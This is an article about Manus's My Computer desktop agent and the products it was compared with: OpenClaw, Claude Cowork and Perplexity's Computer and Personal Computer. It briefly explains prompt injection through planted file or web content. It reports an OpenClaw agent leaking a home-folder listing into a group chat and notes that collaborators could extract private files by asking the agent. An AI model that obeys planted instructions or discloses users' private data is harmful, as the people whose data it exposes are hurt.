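# My Computer, the Manus desktop agent launched in March 2026

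## Manus before March 2026: an agent that worked in the cloud

My Computer is a feature of the Manus desktop app that lets Manus, an AI agent, run commands and work with files on a user's own Mac or Windows PC. Manus released it on 16 March 2026 with a post on the company's website, *Introducing My Computer*. Meta owned the company at the time, but Manus returned to independent operation on 1 September 2026.

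For the year before the launch, the agent did nearly all of its work on computers in data centres.

### How an AI agent works

A chatbot replies to a question with text. In an AI agent, a language model plans steps, uses tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser or a file editor. The company's chief scientist, Yichao Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, described the cycle that Manus follows. For a request to rank twenty job applicants by their résumés, it would run roughly like this:

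1. The user's instruction enters the context, which is the running text that the model reads before every decision.
2. The model writes a plan: read each résumé, note the relevant experience, compare, rank.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short structured line that names one tool and its inputs. The first might open the first résumé.
4. The software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the context. The result may be the text of the résumé or an error message.
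5. The model reads the whole context again, now a little longer, and writes the next call. The cycle repeats until the ranking is ready.

In mid-2025, an average Manus task took about 50 tool calls. Many agent tools work through the command line, or terminal, a text interface for typing commands to a computer. One line can rename hundreds of files or install a program. The command line suits language models because the commands and most of their results are text.

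Manus ran its commands in a cloud sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on the provider's servers. It reached services outside the sandbox, such as a Gmail account, through a connector, a link the user has authorised. The company charges for this work in credits, which users mostly get through a subscription. Sacra's *Manus*, a market-research profile, lists plans from $19 to $199 a month.

In this loop, web pages, files and messages enter the same context as the user's instruction, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. This weakness matters for any agent because it allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a file, page or message and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no access to the model or the platform and steers the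 agent only through content it reads.

### Butterfly Effect and the launch of March 2025

Manus came from Butterfly Effect, a startup that Xiao Hong founded in China in 2022. Xiao had already built and sold a business that made tools for the messaging service WeChat, according to ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025). The new company's first product was Monica, a browser extension that let people use several companies' language models through one interface. Ji, who had left high school at 17 to develop a web browser, joined in late 2022. Zhang Tao became the third co-founder and ran the product side. Xiao had decided early on to look for things to build on top of large models rather than train them, because he thought training made no sense without a much bigger business.

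Between Monica and Manus, the team tried to build an AI browser. RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, a conference listing, mentions this experiment as the origin of the cloud agent. Summify's *Building Manus AI (first ever Manus Meetup)*, an automatic summary of a talk by the team, says they dropped the browser because a person and an AI sharing it got in each other's way, and because few people would give up Chrome. The team concluded that the AI should have its own browser in the cloud, where it could work without interrupting anybody. The summary garbles some names, so its details may be unreliable, but its account fits the product that followed. If the account is right, the team deliberately moved the agent off the user's machine.

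The company opened an invitation-only preview on 6 March 2025. Its demonstrations showed the agent screening résumés, planning trips and analysing stocks, and the company claimed that the agent outperformed OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Resellers listed invitation codes at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, though ChinaTalk doubted that anyone paid so much. Fortune (2025) quoted Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who praised the quality of the results but found the agent slower than Deep Research. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Other users reported factual mistakes and tasks that crashed before finishing. A shortage of computing power probably caused some of these problems, since Zhang admitted that the company had planned its infrastructure only for demonstrations. The waiting list reached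 3.5 million people before general access opened in May.

People immediately asked whose models Manus used. A user on X asked Manus for the code that ran inside its sandbox and received it. The files indicated that Manus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported that Ji then confirmed the basic design. Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that its developer had fine-tuned. It divided the work among several agents. A planner and a knowledge agent worked in the background, while the user dealt only with an executor, which could not see the other agents' information. Ji said that this kept each agent's context short.

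On 11 March 2025 the company announced a partnership with the Qwen team to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models and computing platforms, according to TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025). The company later shelved the Chinese version and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In a July interview, published as a machine transcript in Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI*, Zhang named only Anthropic and Google as suppliers. Both bar service in certain countries, which Zhang gave as one reason for the move to Singapore.

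Zhang also defended the lack of an in-house model. Several laboratories now sold very capable models, so a company that built only the agent could pick the best one for each task and skip months of training. Ji had learned the same lesson at an earlier startup, after training models from scratch that GPT-3 suddenly made irrelevant. The drawback was that Manus depended on other companies' models. Anthropic, which supplied the most important component, was by then selling agent features of its own, and OpenAI had released a general agent the day before Zhang's interview. Zhang's answer was that a startup had to move fast enough to stay about three months ahead.

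The cloud agent still sold well. In a December article on Meta's agreement to buy the company, Fortune (2025) reported that Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after its launch.

### A virtual computer for each session

Many AI products could already run a snippet of code, but Manus gave every session a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a complete computer, with its own operating system and disk.

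The team first tried Docker, which packages programs in "containers" that share the host machine's operating system. Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* reports that the containers took 10 to 20 seconds to start and could not do everything a full operating system does, while the agent needed to install applications as a person would. The team switched to E2B, whose virtual machines start in about 150 milliseconds. Tizkova works for E2B, so the article's praise counts for little, but the technical reason is specific and agrees with what outsiders saw. When heise online tested the early version for *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* (2025), the agent tested its code in a sandbox running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and installed missing software by itself, though it also included an outdated reference to Covid in a strategy paper.

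Because each session had its own machine, Manus could expand by adding machines. Manus' *Introducing Wide Research*, from July 2025, presented a feature that splits a large job, such as a survey of the Fortune 500, among many agents working in parallel. Each agent is a complete copy of Manus, with no fixed role such as "manager" or "coder". This required a lot of rented hardware, and in December AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Manus had chosen it as its strategic provider.

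In January 2026 Manus described the sandbox in more detail. The system creates a sandbox when a session needs one and puts it to sleep when it is idle, keeping its files. The system may delete the sandbox after 7 days of continuous sleep for free users, or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user then returns to the task, a new sandbox opens with the uploaded attachments, the finished work and important projects such as slides and websites, but without intermediate code or temporary files.

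Inside the sandbox, the agent had almost no restrictions. It could get root access (full administrator rights), change system files or even format the disk. The company could allow this because any damage would stay within the virtual machine, which the system would replace if the agent ruined it.

That protection covered the machine and the company's servers, but not everything the agent could act on. An email the agent sent through a Gmail connector, for example, left the sandbox permanently. The sandbox could also hold private material, including uploaded documents and access keys for other services. The company warned that anyone a user invited to collaborate on a task could get those files by asking the agent. It automatically switched off connectors in such sessions.

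### Keeping a long task on track

A language model has many chances to lose track of its task in a loop of 50 steps, because the context grows with each result and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Ji's post of July 2025 is the most detailed public account of how Manus dealt with this. The company had rebuilt its framework four times by then, and Ji described the process as largely trial and error.

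The first concern was cost, because Manus read about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every one it wrote. The model goes through the whole context at each step, but providers charge much less for text it has already processed, as long as the context begins exactly as it did before. Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens for such text and $3 for new text. Manus therefore only added to the end of the context. A timestamp precise to the second in the opening lines would have lost the saving at every step.

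Manus applied the same rule to tools. An agent with too many tools picks the wrong one more often, so Manus blocked unsuitable choices at the moment when the model wrote a tool's name. It left all the tool descriptions in place because they came near the start of the context, where removing one would change the opening and raise the bill. Removing a description would also leave earlier steps referring to a tool that no longer existed, which confused the model. The names of browser tools all began with "browser_" and those of command-line tools with "shell_", so the system could allow or forbid a whole group at once.

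Manus used files as memory. A single web page or PDF can fill much of a context, and nobody can know which detail will matter ten steps later. The agent could drop the text of a web page or document from its context as long as it kept the URL or file path, then fetch it again when needed. The sandbox was essential because it gave the agent its own disk for keeping notes.

Manus began a complex task by creating a file named todo.md and ticked off items as it went. Ji explained that the file was mainly for the model. Each time the agent rewrote the list, it repeated its goals at the end of the context, where a model gives them the most weight.

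Manus kept failed attempts and their error messages in its records, because a model that reads about a failure is less likely to repeat it. Developers often delete failed attempts to keep the record tidy. Manus also went against common practice by slightly varying the wording and layout of its records. Without that variation, a model reviewing a batch of twenty résumés, for example, starts to copy the repeated pattern and stops judging each résumé individually.

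These explanations are plausible, though Ji acknowledged that none of them was a universal truth. The post gives prices for the caching but no success rates with and without the to-do list or the preserved errors, so it is hard to say how much each technique contributed. When Manus released version 1.5 in October 2025, it reported that the average task took just under four minutes, down from 15 in April, with a 15% gain in quality on its own tests. Better models from its suppliers may account for part of that improvement, so these figures do not settle the question either.

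Version 1.5 also gave the agent a larger context and added a variant, Manus-1.5-Lite, for which subscribers paid half the usual credits. In December Manus released version 1.6, whose strongest variant, Max, was meant to finish more tasks without help. The company's blog dates version 2.0 to 28 September 2026, though some accounts give that number to the December release. In the first two months of 2026, Manus began supporting Agent Skills, an open format for reusable instructions, and let people use the agent from chat apps.

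### Browser Operator, the first step out of the cloud

The cloud browser had trouble with logins. When an unfamiliar machine in a data centre visits a website, the site may require a password, a code or a test to prove that the visitor is human. Paid databases and company systems were the hardest to reach, and office workers often needed them most.

On 18 November 2025 Manus introduced Browser Operator, an extension that lets the agent act in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in. TestingCatalog's *Manus AI launches Browser Operator extension* noted that it began as a beta for paying subscribers on Chrome and Edge. It opened to everyone on 22 November.

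The user first turns on the "My Browser" connector. When a task needs the browser, Manus asks for permission, which the user grants for that session by clicking "Authorize". The agent then opens a tab in a group named after the task. The user can watch, take over by clicking into the tab, or stop the work by closing it. The extension logs each action. A user can start a task from a phone if the computer at home is on and online. The company warned that dragging items and filling in multi-step forms might not work well yet, and advised users to check what the agent would be able to see on sensitive sites.

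The agent's visit looks like the user's own to the website because it comes from the same internet address and signed-in session. The company advertised this as the main benefit. It also meant that the agent could now make mistakes inside a customer database or a paid account, where starting again on a new machine would not undo them.

The post announcing My Computer four months later said that Manus had until then "lived entirely in the cloud". That leaves out Browser Operator, though the extension gave the agent no access to the computer outside the browser.

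### What the cloud agent could not reach

The most obvious gap was access to local files. Users could attach documents to a task and, from December 2025, connect Google Drive, but the agent could not look through a folder on their disk. They had to upload files to the cloud before the agent could work on them, then download the results. This was a small matter for one contract but a nuisance for a large photo archive or a software project that changed all day.

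The agent also could not use programs installed on the user's computer, such as a professional application the user had already bought and set up. It could add software to its sandbox, but only software that runs on Linux. This ruled out Xcode, Apple's program for building Mac and iPhone apps, which runs only on a Mac. In July 2025 the company still expected to solve this in the cloud. Zhang spoke of giving the agent virtual Windows and Android machines alongside the Linux one, so that it could use many more apps.

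Adding more virtual machines would not have given the agent access to the user's own hardware. Many computers contain a graphics processor, or GPU, which can train or run AI models but sits idle for most of the day. In January 2026 the company still presented it as an advantage that its sandboxes used none of the user's local resources. In its March launch post for My Computer, the company suggested that users let the agent use their idle GPUs and any Mac mini they had left running.

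## OpenClaw, Perplexity and the move to users' own machines

Programmers had agents on their own computers before most other people did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a developer's machine. Developers soon used it for almost everything else, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Between November 2025 and March 2026, three products offered something similar to a wider public: OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and Perplexity's Personal Computer. When Manus released My Computer on 16 March, people were already using the first two, while Personal Computer had only a waiting list.

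### From a WhatsApp tool to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on a machine they control and instruct through ordinary chat apps. The developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project.

Press accounts disagree about when OpenClaw appeared. The Next Web's *Meta's Manus AI agent arrives on your desktop to take on OpenClaw* (2026), published on 18 March, dates its arrival to the previous month. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, published in February, says it launched "barely a month ago". The project's own records go back further. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 24 November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked the saved versions of the README, the page that introduces the project, and found that the first dates from the same morning.

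That first version was called Warelay, for "WhatsApp relay", and was a command-line tool for WhatsApp messages. Willison lists the later names as Clawdis (3 December), Clawdbot (4 January 2026), Moltbot (27 January) and OpenClaw (30 January). Steinberger gave up Clawdbot after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, then replaced Moltbot three days later because it "never quite rolled off the tongue". A wiki article titled *OpenClaw* has the right release date but mistakenly gives the original name as Clawdbot, probably because, according to OpenClaw's own history, the assistant itself was called "Clawd" from 25 November while the software around it had other names.

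The dates given in the press fit the project's rise to fame much better than its release. On 30 January the repository had 117,532 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like) and 16,578 forks (copies made for further work). Steinberger's post on OpenClaw's website announcing the final name also reported 2 million visitors in a single week. By 25 March the number of stars had nearly tripled to more than 335,000, and the project had more than 65,000 forks and 1,379 contributors, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026), an unofficial bulletin.

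Stars show attention but are weak evidence of how many people kept an agent running. The Next Web reported millions of downloads within days but gave no source. The newsletter counted 5,046 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Homebrew is one of several ways to install OpenClaw, so the total was certainly higher, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

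OpenClaw has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. The project could therefore outlast its founder's involvement. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger was still setting up the foundation then. OpenClaw's later documentation describes the foundation as an independent non-profit with several donors, including OpenAI, none of whom directs the project.

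### How OpenClaw works

The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. If the Gateway crashes, the operating system can restart it automatically.

Suppose a user on a train asks the agent, by WhatsApp, to find a plumber's invoice on the computer at home and send it to an accountant. The request would go through these steps:

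1. WhatsApp delivers the message to the Gateway on the home computer.
2. The Gateway starts a turn of the agent. The model receives the message together with its standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations and a list of the skills it can use.
3. The model writes a tool call, such as a command that searches the Downloads folder for the word "invoice".
4. OpenClaw runs the command on the home computer and returns the result to the model.
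5. The cycle repeats until the email has gone out, and the Gateway sends a confirmation over WhatsApp.

OpenClaw runs the same loop that Manus ran in its cloud, but its commands act on the user's own computer. According to OpenClaw's README, the agent's tools run directly on the host machine in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox. In an early accident on 3 December 2025, Steinberger's agent ran a command that lists everything in the user's home folder, then posted the whole list in a group chat.

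The agent can also start work without a message. A periodic "heartbeat" makes it check whether anything needs doing, and the user can schedule jobs for fixed times. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* singled out the way the agent reads files, sends emails and operates the browser unprompted while its owner sleeps.

Other devices can join as "nodes". A phone can give the agent access to its camera or location, and a second computer can let the agent record its screen. New devices normally need the owner's approval, although the Gateway can automatically accept a connection from the machine it runs on. By default, the Gateway listens only on an address that other computers cannot reach, so users connect from elsewhere through a private network or an encrypted tunnel.

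A skill is a folder that equips the agent for a new job. Its SKILL.md file contains written instructions for using a tool. OpenClaw's *Skills* (2026), from the Clawdbot period, lists three places where the software looks for these folders: the installation itself, a shared folder on the machine and the agent's own working folder. The software skips skills whose required programs or settings are missing. According to OpenClaw's guide to ClawHub, its online registry, users can find more skills there and install one with a single typed command. The folders follow the same Agent Skills format that Manus adopted in early 2026. Skills can come from strangers, and researchers soon examined the security implications.

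By the time Manus launched its desktop feature, OpenClaw had also added an official way to attach to a Chrome session in which the user is already signed in. The option arrived in version 2026.3.13, from mid-March, according to OpenClaw's release notes. Manus had offered the same kind of access through Browser Operator since November.

### What an OpenClaw user sets up and pays for

The software is free but doesn't include a model. The user chooses one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider and usually enters an API key, a code that lets the software call the model and the provider bill the user for each token. The user also has to link a chat account and decide who may give the agent orders. On Telegram, for instance, the user enters the numeric ID of each permitted sender.

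Users must next choose where to run the Gateway. Many bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, because it can stay on all day. OpenClaw's *FAQ*, in a later version, says they don't need one, because a rented server with one processor core, 1 GB of memory and about 500 MB of disk space is enough. A laptop gives the agent direct access to the user's files and a visible browser, but the agent stops whenever the laptop sleeps. A rented server keeps running but has no direct access to those files. As a compromise, the FAQ suggests keeping the Gateway on a machine that is always on and pairing the laptop with it as a node. OpenClaw's "local" agent may therefore run in a data centre, as long as the user controls the server.

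Running costs are hard to predict because the heartbeat uses paid tokens even when the agent has nothing to do. In the sceptical blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?*, uzyn complained that each heartbeat loads the agent's full memory into the prompt. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens every half hour would use 480,000 tokens a day. At $3 per million tokens, Claude Sonnet's mid-2025 price for new text, that would cost $1.44 a day, or about $43 a month, before the agent did anything useful. Caching or a cheaper model would lower the bill, and a longer memory would raise it.

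A flat-rate subscription could avoid paying by the token. OpenClaw's *docs* from the Clawdbot period listed Claude and OpenAI subscriptions as optional sign-in methods. But uzyn wrote that using a Claude subscription this way broke Anthropic's terms and that the company was banning accounts. On 27 March, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting subscribers' access to Claude in open agent platforms, and offered open models as a replacement. Users could switch because OpenClaw let them choose their model, but those who had built their routines around Claude had to find another model or pay by the token.

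### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine on the user's computer

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview in its Mac app, at first only for subscribers to the Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month. It extended access to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, then released a Windows version on 10 February. Cowork has the same foundations as Claude Code, but users don't have to open a terminal.

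The user chooses a folder and describes a task, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. The agent plans the task and carries it out, and Anthropic said the agent asks before any significant action. It can read, change and create files in that folder, but it cannot access folders the user has not attached.

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) tested Cowork on launch day with a folder of blog drafts. Cowork found 46 drafts from the previous three months, ran 44 web searches to see which of them Willison had already published, and recommended three, but one of those had already appeared on another site. The folder's path in Cowork's commands did not look like a Mac path, so Willison guessed that the agent was working in some kind of container. Willison then had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork uses Apple's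 virtualization framework to start a complete Linux system on the Mac.

Cowork runs a sandbox like Manus' cloud sandbox on the user's own computer and gives it access to selected folders. A faulty command can ruin the virtual machine without harming the Mac. The selected folders lack this protection, and Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to. Cowork's commands run in Linux, so they cannot start Mac programs such as Xcode, which Manus' cloud agent could not do either.

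Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, written for companies that run the desktop app with models from other cloud providers, describes a firm limit on what the agent's commands can reach. On Windows, only the user can attach a network drive. The agent's file tools can then read and write files on it, but its commands cannot access it. To run a script on those files, the agent must first copy them to a local folder.

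### Perplexity's Computer and Personal Computer

Perplexity, the AI search company, launched an agent called Computer on 25 February 2026. Despite its name, it ran entirely in the cloud. The user stated a goal, and Computer divided the work among 19 models from several companies. Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents* reported that Computer used Claude Opus 4.6 for central reasoning, Gemini for deep research and Grok for quick tasks. Each task ran in its own isolated environment. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it.

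Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, presented the cloud as the safer choice. In an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), he compared OpenClaw's broad access to files, passwords and settings to malware, because it could so easily damage or expose data. Two weeks later, on 11 March, Perplexity announced a product that also had broad local access.

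Personal Computer is software that runs continuously on a Mac mini supplied by the customer. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* described it as a hybrid. Perplexity's servers do the planning and reasoning, and a program on the Mac mini gives them access to local files, applications and open sessions. The user can control it from another device. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) listed Perplexity's promised safeguards: approval for sensitive actions, a full record of each session and a kill switch. These partly answer Srinivas' objection to OpenClaw, but the software still has the kind of access he objected to.

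Perplexity's Max plan cost $200 a month and included 10,000 credits, and customers had to provide their own Mac. Perplexity announced its product five days before Manus released My Computer, but in March people could only join a waiting list. The rollout to Max subscribers began on 16 April, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), a month after My Computer's release.

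### The designs side by side

The table shows the products as they stood in mid-March 2026.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork | Perplexity Computer | Perplexity Personal Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | At a provider the user picks, or on the user's hardware | Anthropic's cloud service | In the cloud, with 19 models at launch | In the cloud |
| Where commands run | On the machine that hosts the Gateway, or on a paired device | In a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer | In an isolated cloud environment | In the cloud, with a local program acting on the Mac mini |
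| Files in reach | Whatever the user's account can open, unless the user restricts it | Folders the user attaches | Files in the cloud task and linked services | Files, apps and open sessions on the Mac mini |
| Who maintains it | Steinberger and volunteers, with a foundation planned | Anthropic | Perplexity | Perplexity |
| Cost | Free software, plus model use and any server | From $20 a month | $200 a month | $200 a month, plus a Mac mini |
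| Status on 16 March | Available | Research preview on all paid plans | Available to Max subscribers | Waiting list |

With every product, the models mostly ran in data centres. The products differed far more in where commands ran and how much of the computer those commands could access. OpenClaw offered the widest access and left the user to restrict it, while Cowork started with no access and let the user add one folder at a time.

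### Why people wanted a local agent, and why others preferred a managed one

OpenClaw's supporters talked first about ownership. In the announcement, Steinberger promised "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." and contrasted OpenClaw with services that keep customers' data on their own servers. Supporters also valued being able to inspect the code, change it and switch models without losing the agent's memory.

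Others liked what it could do. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes Federico Viticci, the founder of MacStories, who ran it on a Mac mini and called it "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI in a while". People were using it to summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights from chat apps they already had open. An early user quoted by United Nations University described messaging the agent "like a coworker" who could do anything a person could do at a Mac mini.

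Running an agent on the user's own machine protects privacy less than the slogans suggest. Files can stay on the user's disk, but when an agent that uses a hosted model opens one, the text goes to the model's provider, as OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges. Only a local model keeps all the data on the user's machine. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for running local models, promotes them for their privacy and the savings on API fees, but OpenClaw's FAQ advises most people against them, even for casual chats. Models small enough for an ordinary graphics card cut off long contexts and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. A user who wanted both privacy and a capable agent needed expensive hardware.

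Supporters of managed products cared most about setup. Srinivas said that OpenClaw "took our own engineers a long time to set up", and listed terminals, API keys and permissions among the obstacles. He said "even your mom" could delegate a task to Perplexity's Computer by text. Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, evidently did not think it was ready for everyone either. When he joined OpenAI, he said his next goal was an agent "even my mum can use", which would take a lot more thought about safety.

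Some technically skilled people doubted OpenClaw for other reasons. One of them, uzyn, considered its heartbeat an ordinary scheduled job and its memory a set of text files, and thought chatting over Telegram gave less control than a proper development tool. uzyn also thought Claude Code could handle research and email more cleanly, without a server to maintain. This argument matters less to people who want to send a request from a phone and have a computer at home do the work, which was much of OpenClaw's appeal.

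Perplexity, like Manus, relied heavily on other companies' models, and The Next Web said Perplexity's core challenge was persuading people to pay $200 a month when they could go straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Srinivas answered that "the orchestration is the product", meaning that customers would pay for software that gives each part of a job to the most suitable model. OpenClaw could also route work among models, at no charge. Perplexity could add a finished product and take responsibility for keeping it running. The Next Web described My Computer in similar terms, as the polished, paid alternative for people who found OpenClaw's setup intimidating.

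## The launch of My Computer and how a task runs

Manus announced My Computer on 16 March 2026 as the core capability of a new application, Manus Desktop. Users could download the app that day and run it on a computer they already owned. The same week, Manus released connectors for Meta Ads Manager, Instagram and Instagram's Creator Marketplace, all products of Meta, which owned Manus at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Manus Debuts App to Link AI Agents to Personal PCs*.

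### Installing the app and choosing a folder

To set up My Computer, the user downloads Manus Desktop, signs in with a Manus account, clicks "My computer" and adds the local folders that the agent should work with. Finally, the user selects a folder and authorises it. The user doesn't have to enter an API key or link a chat account, which OpenClaw users usually have to do.

The Mac version of My Computer was for Apple Silicon, the Apple processors that began replacing Intel's in Macs in late 2020, as Hall noted in *Meta’s Manus launches ‘My Computer’*. Manus' offer of the feature to "all macOS and Windows users" was therefore too broad. *Troubleshooting the "My Computer" Feature Not Appearing or Connecting*, from Manus, lists the M1 to M4 chips as supported and warns that macOS Tahoe, Apple's 2025 release, may have compatibility gaps. Owners of Intel Macs are likely to see the error "Application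 not supported on this Mac", for which Manus has no workaround.

The Windows app needs Windows 10 or 11. According to *Manus Download*, a page on the German site WinFuture (Zick, 2026), it takes up about 400 MB of disk space and can be installed through the Microsoft Store or with a separate installer.

Manus has no Linux version of the app, although its own cloud sandboxes run Linux. Users therefore can't run it on a small rented Linux server, which is the cheapest way to keep an agent running all day and a common choice for OpenClaw. People with unsupported computers can still use Manus in a browser, but without My Computer. Manus said that using the wrong version was the most common reason people could not find the feature.

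### What it cost

The launch post did not mention a price. The app is free to download, but the agent uses credits from the user's Manus account. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Manus launches desktop app for Mac and Windows with AI agent* (2026) reported on 19 March that free users had limited access and that paid plans started at $20 a month, or $17 with annual billing. The news site Claw Times, citing Manus' pricing page, listed 4,000 credits for $20 and 40,000 for $200, so a credit cost half a cent on either plan. A Manus help page from spring 2026 listed a free allowance of 1,000 credits on registration and then 300 a day, which were worth $1.50 at the paid rate.

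Free users were also limited to Manus 1.6 Lite for agent tasks, while paying users could choose Lite, 1.6 or 1.6 Max, according to Manus' *What are the differences between Chat and Agent mode*. A free user who got a poor result from My Computer would not know whether a stronger variant would have done better.

A task on the user's own computer uses as many credits as an equivalent task in the cloud, even if the user's graphics processor does the heavy computation. This is surprising because Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?* lists cloud virtual machines among what credits cover, along with model tokens and outside services. Manus explains that a local task still relies on the company's servers for planning and decisions.

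The virtual machines may also be too cheap to affect the price much. AWS said that each Manus sandbox uses 5 MiB of memory and that one server could run thousands of them at once. If model tokens make up most of the bill, Manus saves very little by running commands on a customer's machine.

Leaving the app open costs nothing, and neither does an ordinary conversation in chat mode. OpenClaw's heartbeat, by contrast, makes idle time cost money.

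### Planning in the cloud, commands on the user's computer

My Computer keeps Manus's existing loop. The model still runs in a data centre, but the commands now run in the terminal on the user's Mac or PC.

Manus explained on its help page about credits that the app can use the local machine to run scripts or train models, but that planning and decision-making "still rely on the core Manus cloud infrastructure". In its November 2026 documentation, Manus stated more directly that it plans and decides each step in its cloud and that the commands run on the user's computer.

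The output of each command then has to travel back to the cloud, because the model needs it to choose the next step. Manus confirms part of this, stating that when the agent reads a file, the file's content becomes part of the task. The documentation does not explain how the app and the servers exchange messages, or whether the app shortens long outputs before sending them.

Manus suggested that people use an idle graphics processor to run a language model on their own hardware, but the agent would start that model from the terminal like any other program. The model in Manus' cloud would still make the decisions. With OpenClaw, a local model can make those decisions.

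Unlike Claude Cowork, Manus works in the computer's own terminal, so it can use whatever the owner has installed, including Mac software. But there is no virtual machine to contain a faulty command.

### What typed commands can and cannot do

Suppose an accountant has 400 invoices with names such as "scan_0041.pdf" and wants each name to start with the date and the supplier. By hand, this means opening, reading and renaming 400 files. In a Mac's terminal, one line renames one file:

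`mv scan_0041.pdf 2026-02-14_Harlow.pdf`

The model can write a short script that repeats that line for every file in the folder, and the computer then renames them all in seconds. If the model made a separate tool call for each file, the job would take 400 calls, eight times as many as the average Manus task took in mid-2025.

The script must also find each invoice's date and supplier. If every invoice has the same layout, the script can extract them from the PDF's text with a fixed pattern, and the text doesn't have to leave the computer. If the invoices come from dozens of suppliers with different layouts, the model would probably have to read many of them itself, which takes longer, uses more credits and sends their contents to the cloud.

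Building software suits the terminal for a similar reason. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, prints its error messages as text, usually with the number of the faulty line. The agent can read the message, correct the line and compile again until the errors are gone. Xcode comes with command-line tools, so an agent on a Mac can build an app without opening Xcode's windows, which Manus' cloud agent could not do.

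The method fails with programs that people can operate only through windows, menus and buttons. A typed command can open such a program, but the terminal does not show what is on the screen and cannot press an "Export" button. Manus' *What is the "My Computer" feature capable of?* contrasts the company's approach with graphical automation tools and says that the agent works "primarily" through the command line.

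An agent can work around the problem for some programs. It can edit an Excel spreadsheet with a Python script without opening Excel. Some Mac applications accept commands from scripts, and many professional programs have a command-line version. But the agent would be unable to use a bookkeeping program that stores its records in a private format and produces reports only from a menu. Manus' promise at launch that the agent could "launch and control your local applications" was therefore true of only some applications. The company added control through the screen in September 2026.

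### The company's examples

Manus's launch post contains five main examples. Only one describes something a person had actually done. Manus introduced the other four as situations to consider or imagine.

In a real case, an employee asked Manus to build a Mac app that translates meetings and displays subtitles in real time. The agent created the project, wrote the code in Swift, Apple's programming language, fixed the errors and packaged the app, all through terminal commands. Manus reported that this took twenty minutes and that the employee never opened Xcode or wrote any code.

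The twenty minutes are plausible, because the job consists of text-based steps that the terminal handles well. macOS also has built-in speech recognition and translation, which the app may have used for the hardest parts. But Manus did not publish the code, report how often the employee had to correct the agent or measure the accuracy of the subtitles. A working first version also takes much less work than an app that can handle bad microphones and people talking over each other.

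Another example is a florist with thousands of unsorted photographs of bouquets, potted plants and customers. The florist asks Manus to organise them, and within minutes the agent identifies what is in each picture, creates subfolders and moves the files. A terminal command such as `mv` can move the files, but identifying what is in the pictures requires a model. Manus did not say whether that model runs in the cloud or on the florist's computer.

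If the cloud model examines the photographs, the agent has to upload them, perhaps as smaller copies. At full size, 3,000 photographs of 3 MB each come to 9 GB. Examining them one at a time, at one second each, would take 50 minutes, so to finish "in minutes" the agent would have to examine many at once or run a fast image-recognition program locally. The accountant's invoices, which Manus also expected to take minutes, are easier to process if their layouts are regular.

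Manus gave fewer details about idle hardware. It suggested using a graphics processor to train a machine-learning model or run a language model, and turning an unused Mac mini into an assistant available around the clock. The cloud model could write a training script, and the local machine could run it for hours and return only a few lines of progress. The training data could stay on the user's disk. Local training is probably the best use of My Computer for someone with a large private dataset, but Manus named no model, dataset or training time. Under its credit rules, a task's cost depends on its duration and complexity, so a long training run might cost more than a short one even though the user supplies the processor and the electricity.

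My Computer also works with Manus' existing Scheduled Tasks. For instance, a user can have the agent tidy the Downloads folder every morning or write a weekly report from local data.

### A contract sent from a home computer

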